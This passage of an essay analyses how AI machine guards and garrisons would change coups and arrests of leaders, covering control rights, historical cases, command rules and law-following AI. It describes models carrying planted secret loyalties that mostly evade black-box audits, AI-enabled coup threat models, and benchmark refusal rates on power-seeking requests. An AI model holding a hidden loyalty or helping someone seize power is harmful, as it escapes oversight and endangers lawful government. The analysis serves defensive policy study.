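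Davidson and colleagues also describe two ways a ruler's machines could fail him. One is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the apparent master. They think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to benefit, and *AI Integrity* (2026) likewise singles out executives among the insiders who could plant such a loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside tests of AI models with a planted loyalty mostly missed it, even when the testers knew whom it served, though checks of the training data could find it. The other danger is exclusive access, in which a few people control far more capable AI than anyone else and could defeat even a loyal guard.

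### Control rights

Somebody has to be able to give a guard machine orders, change its rules, update it and switch it off. These powers are its control rights, and the machine can be relied on to protect the leader only as long as the people who hold them don't interfere with it. The strongest argument that machines would not end defection is that the choice to defect would pass to these people. This is an inference from how human guards have behaved, because no ruler has yet had a machine guard.

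Commanders could order the machines to stand aside. Engineers could change which orders the machines accept, and suppliers could shape the models before the ruler saw them. The people who run the communication links could decide whether an order arrived, as Beda's operators did with telephone calls in 1991. Each of them could do more damage than a disloyal sentry, who can open one gate on one night. An engineer who changes a rule, for example, may change it for every gate.

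A plot would also need fewer recruits. In the earlier illustration about North Korea, a plot with ten recruits stayed secret about 11 percent of the time. With three recruits, each still having a one-in-five chance of informing, it would stay secret 51 percent of the time. But a ruler can watch three people far more closely than ten. If closer vetting raised each recruit's chance of informing to one in two, the plot would stay secret only 12.5 percent of the time. Putin reportedly has surveillance systems in his bodyguards' homes, and a ruler with machine guards would have good reason to put them in his engineers' homes too.

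Anthropic withheld a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of the model's hacking ability. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, an essay published afterwards, in May 2026, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such models reduce the number of people who must cooperate to cause serious disruption. Its author thinks the nearer danger is that a handful of private actors decide who can use the most powerful AI and who can prepare defences against it. Plotters would then try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls access.

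Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Several large companies had access and nobody is known to have used the model in a coup, so *The coup that arrived early*, a 2026 essay on the website LessWrong, goes too far in saying that this selective access made Forethought's threat models look like "a description of the present". In June, Anthropic also released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues, more usefully, that a company able to grant access is worth capturing.

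### The Anthropic ruling

An American lawsuit shows how a government may react when a supplier keeps some control over its models. Anthropic's contract terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic would not relax its terms, and in early 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

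On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority opinion gives three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

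Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority replied that the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies. CCIA thinks this reading threatens ordinary licensing terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

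Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled the other way in August on a parallel designation under a different law. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's evidence in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and she found that the government had no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. Anthropic said in September that it was considering further review of the appeals ruling, according to ABC News.

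The appeals ruling concerns government purchasing, and the judges gave the department extra deference because national security was involved. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about guards, but it shows that a government can regard a machine that may refuse orders as a danger even when the supplier states its limits openly.

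A ruler buying machine guards would probably reason the same way. He might choose a supplier that builds in no refusals, or have his own engineers train the model. Either way, someone would still hold control rights, and a quiet state engineer may be harder to judge than a company that publishes its terms. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A ruler could also decline to buy a model, but giving it up would be much riskier once it was already running his guards.

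### Whose consent the bodyguard's five jobs need

Machines would change who has to cooperate for each of a bodyguard's jobs to get done. The right-hand column of the table is inference and assumes machines much more capable than those of 2026.

| Job | With human bodyguards | With machine bodyguards |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Agents who hear of a plot and the officers who pass on their reports | Whoever decides what the system flags and who receives the alerts |
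| Control of access | The guards at the gate and their commander | Whoever can edit the list of people allowed in |
| Armed defence | Enough of the shift to put up a fight | Whoever can authorise force or switch the machines off |
| Communications | Operators and signallers | Network staff and equipment suppliers |
| Custody | The bodyguards in the room, the drivers and the pilots | Whoever controls the doors, the vehicles and the nearest machines |

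Machines might improve warning of plots the most, because they can send every alert to the ruler and a second service at once, whereas an officer who hears of a plot can withhold the report. But many plots begin in private conversation, and facial recognition cannot reveal what two ministers intend.

Replacing human guards with machines would change access to a leader less than one might expect. The guards at Foros opened the gates because General Plekhanov was entitled to enter, and a machine checking a list of authorized visitors would have opened them for the same reason. If the machine had been programmed to let only Gorbachev admit visitors, Plekhanov would have had to change that rule first.

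Machines could make armed defence more reliable, because human guards can fail a ruler by staying in their quarters. Machines would change communications least, because signallers and engineers already control them. The Soviet communications service, for example, isolated Gorbachev.

A ruler who replaced human bodyguards with machines would lose the most if someone tried to detain him. A human bodyguard who receives a strange order can hesitate, ask the ruler about it or warn him. A machine newly instructed to keep the president indoors would do none of this unless its designers had provided for it, and he might not learn of the change until he tried to leave.

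### Why a machine garrison is more dangerous

A capital garrison helps check plots partly because it is large and slow. Many officers have to agree, word spreads while the troops are moving, and some units arrive late or find a reason not to come. This hampers a government as well as its enemies, as the Wagner mutiny showed, but also makes it hard for one person to take a capital overnight.

Suppose a coup needs eight battalions, and each commander independently has a 25 percent chance of refusing. All eight obey about 10 percent of the time ($0.75^8$), and on average two refuse. Now suppose the battalions are machines running the same software under the same control rights, with a 25 percent chance that the software refuses. All eight then obey 75 percent of the time, and otherwise none do. The average number of obedient battalions is six in both cases, but the machines almost never split,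 so a plotter need not fear that two battalions will oppose the other six.

Machines that obey whoever holds a given post would sometimes help the legitimate side. In December 1979 the commander of Seoul's garrison, Jang Tae-wan, opposed Chun Doo-hwan's coup, but his troops followed officers below him. Such machines would have kept obeying Jang, and Chun might well have failed unless he had taken control of them first.

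Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A garrison could therefore be dangerous without being fully automated. They also imagine officers who all rely on the same AI adviser, which tells them that a coup already has broad support. The officers would still be human, but plotters would not have to win them over through separate calls and rumours.

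### Three arrests replayed with machines

Any account of how past coups would have gone with machine guards is speculation, and the result depends on who controls the machines. The simplest assumption is that they obey whoever commanded the human guards at the time.

If machines had guarded China's leaders in Beijing in October 1976, Wang Dongxing would have controlled them. Hua Guofeng could have asked for the arrests, but only Wang could have ordered the machines to make them. Wang could have refused, as could any technician who realised what the instructions were for. Machines would have changed little, because the human guards obeyed without any known refusal. Wang Hongwen's bodyguards would also have been machines under Wang Dongxing's control, so they would have protected Wang Hongwen no better than the men did.

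If machines had guarded Mao, he would have had to win the loyalty of a few engineers instead of the guard regiment's recruits. After his death, those engineers would have been as free to help Hua as Wang was. Hua would still have needed people to take over the broadcasting station.

Gorbachev would probably have fared worse at Foros in August 1991 if machines had guarded him. Kryuchkov and Plekhanov controlled his guard through the KGB, so they could have stayed in Moscow and ordered the machines to confine him, and nobody at the villa could have refused. Gorbachev would not have had the few guards who stayed loyal to him. If anyone had wanted to harm him, machines under Plekhanov's orders would not have stopped them.

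Machines would have made more difference in Moscow. The committee failed partly because it could not rely on soldiers and special forces to act against Yeltsin and the crowds. A machine garrison under Kryuchkov or the defence minister, Yazov, would have carried out orders to do so, and Yeltsin might never have reached the tank. But someone would still have had to enter a definite order. If Mikhailov is right that soldiers did not treat verbal instructions as orders, and nobody on the committee would sign a written order, the machines might have sat idle too.

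In Seoul in January 2025, the chief of the Presidential Security Service ordered his officers to keep investigators away from Yoon, and he could have used machines to do the same. On the 15th, most of the guards stayed in their waiting rooms, which left the road open. Machines already set to block the road would have kept blocking it until someone stopped them, so an operator would have had to act to let the investigators through.

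If machines had replaced the guards, Kim Seong-hoon, the acting chief, who wanted to resist, would have needed the cooperation of a few operators instead of hundreds of guards. The investigators' letter about prosecution and pensions could still have worked on the operators, perhaps better than it did on the guards, because each operator would have been easy to identify. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, could have ordered the machines to stand aside as the service's lawful superior, but he had declined to give that order to the human guards. If Kim had kept the operators' cooperation, the police would have had to wait or fight armed machines to carry out a court's warrant.

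Guards using their own judgment gave a captive president some protection at Foros and allowed another president to be arrested in Seoul. If machines under the same commanders had replaced them, no guard could have used that judgment in either place.

### Four rules of command

The outcomes depend on whether the designers make the machines obey a particular person, whoever holds an office, a committee, or the law.

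| Rule | Disputed order | Incapacitated leader | Lawful removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the person | His word settles it, even if the order is illegal | Nobody can command the guard until an heir takes over | The guard resists |
| Obey the office | Someone has to certify who holds the office | The successor takes command if the certifier is honest | The guard accepts it once the transfer is official |
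| Obey a committee | A vote settles it, unless the members tie | The other members can act | The guard accepts it if enough members agree |
| Obey the law | A court or the machine's own reading settles it | Command follows the legal order of succession | The guard accepts it if it recognises the court's order |

Making the machines obey the ruler personally is the rule most attractive to him, but it makes him more valuable to kidnap. In 2020, soldiers forced Mali's president to resign on television. Captors who could also force a ruler to command his machines would gain control of his guard. Designers could have the machines ignore orders given under duress, but someone would have to define duress, and a machine might mistake a frightened ruler for a captive one. The rule also fails when the ruler dies. If Mao had had such machines, they would have had no one to obey after his death on 9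 September 1976, unless he had named an heir to their controls, which would have given the heir a reason to hasten the succession.

Machines built to obey whoever holds an office could follow a new leader after a death or an election, but this would give great power to whoever certifies a vacancy. If machines at Foros had accepted a medical certificate, the doctors whom the plotters pressed for a diagnosis could have given Yanaev control of Gorbachev's guard by signing one. The designers would also have to distinguish between holding an office and exercising its powers. After his impeachment, Yoon was still president while Choi exercised the powers, so a machine told only to obey "the president" might have wrongly followed Yoon.

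One option is to let a committee authorise the leader's arrest. In Beijing in 1976, the obvious committee was the Politburo's Standing Committee, but the Gang of Four held two of its four seats and could have blocked Hua's order to arrest them. A vote in the full Politburo would have warned them. In the Soviet Union, a sensible designer might have put the KGB chairman, the defence minister and the vice-president on the committee, but all three joined the 1991 plot against Gorbachev.

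If a committee has $n$ members, an order needs $k$ approvals and each member is disloyal with probability $p$, then the chance that disloyal members can misuse the guard by themselves is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The table is based on a committee of five, where each member has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal. In the last column, all the members are instead loyal, but each has a 20 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

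| Approvals needed | Disloyal members can misuse the guard | A legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three approvals out of five looks like a good compromise, based on numbers that hold only if the members decide independently. If one man appoints all five, or if they have already met to plan a coup, most of the protection disappears.

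Requiring the machines to follow the law would have worked best in Seoul. If they had been designed to respect a warrant until a higher court cancelled it, they would have let the investigators in on 3 January. In Beijing they would have refused Hua's order, because neither the Politburo nor the Central Committee had voted for the arrests.

A usurper can also make law. A machine guard that obeyed any court sitting in the capital would have served Niger's junta once a court had stripped Bazoum of his immunity. To refuse, the machine would have to judge whether the court was legitimate, and many rulers would not tolerate a guard that made such judgments.

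### Can machines be made to follow the law?

The best-known proposal for the fourth rule comes from the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains their proposal that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions serve the people they work for. The idea draws on agency law, under which a human employee or representative keeps an independent duty to obey the law.

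The threat of punishment helps keep human guards lawful, but it may not work on machines. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, very capable agents may be impossible to disable, and an AI system's motives may be too unlike a person's for threats to deter it. The alternative is to design agents that accept the law as a reason for acting, so they obey without being threatened.

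*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent, which can make them hard to translate into rules for AI systems. This would matter for a machine guard, because a locked door may be protection or unlawful detention depending on why somebody locked it. Forethought lists other open questions, including which laws an AI system should have to follow and how it should decide whether an act is likely to break one.

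Tests of existing chatbots give some idea of how far such systems are from being dependable guards. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models with requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 23.6 percent of requests to take power from another party. They refused 13.8 percent when that party was an individual and 41.3 percent when it was a whole society.

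The models refused least when a request involved taking power from one person, which is a problem for anyone guarding a president, because plotters would describe a palace coup that way. A coup can also take power from a whole society, but a machine might not classify it as such. The requests came through a chat window and named no methods, so the results offer little direct evidence of how a robot would treat an arrest order. They do suggest that the choice of model would matter, since average refusal rates on requests about power ranged from about 1 to 35 percent across models.

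*Blind Refusal* (2026) found the opposite fault when it tested whether models would help people evade rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The 18 model configurations helped in between 7.7 and 58 percent of such cases. They discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in more than half the cases, but often refused anyway. A guard built on such a model might well enforce a usurper's decree even if it recognized that the decree was questionable.

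A model's country of origin may also matter. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek refused 90.3 percent of test requests about China but only 11.1 percent of those about foreign countries. Three other Chinese models also refused more often when the subject was China. These tests cover only what a model will write, but they are a reason to ask whose interpretation of the law a "law-following" guard would apply.

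### Dividing control, and who could undo it

Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to stop one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together, but only after several people approved its orders. Bigger changes to the group's objective would need more approvals, and a court could perhaps veto unlawful orders.

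Leaving small groups under separate officers would restore some of the garrison's slow, divided response. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human disobedience with helping to avoid nuclear war and asks whether military AI can leave room for it. Separate command is one way to leave that room, but it would also restore the weakness Chun exploited, since plotters could again recruit a few well-placed colonels.

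Requiring several approvals suits a garrison better than a bodyguard, who may have only seconds to stop a drone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander can intervene, or while out of contact with one. The rules could let the machines stop drones without approval but require it before they detain a person or move the ruler. This would not work against a gunman at the door, because even a minute's delay would be too long.

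Davidson and colleagues also raise the possibility of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Such a ban could work for a garrison, leaving its human troops to deal with any uprising, but it could hardly work for a leader's bodyguards, because the people most likely to attack or arrest him are citizens. Unarmed machines that delayed intruders until human guards arrived would be a compromise, though the leader would again depend on human guards.

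They also recommend a remote off-switch, controlled by humans and separate from the AI, so that someone could shut the weapons down if they joined a coup. For a garrison, parliament or a court might reasonably hold the switch. For a bodyguard, it would give one more person the power to leave the ruler defenceless just before an arrest. Buying machines from several suppliers makes it less likely that one company controls the whole guard but more likely that at least one supplier is disloyal. Dividing the bodyguards from the communications service involves a similar trade-off.

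Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they leave written traces that other systems can check. If machines had blocked the road in Seoul, an investigator could have used these records to see who ordered them to do it. But guard services are secretive, and government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the records might be available only to the people who gave the orders.

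A ruler might also remove the safeguards. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues put some hope in contracts, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Anthropic case has weakened that hope, because the Department of War excluded the company without changing its terms. A ruler could do the same to any supplier that insisted on limits, as long as another supplier would sell him machines without them.

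Forethought wants legislatures to set the rules. It says that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that officials could withdraw it at any time. A statute would be harder to discard, but only where the legislature is independent, which it is not in Russia and North Korea, where the leader decides what the parliament passes.
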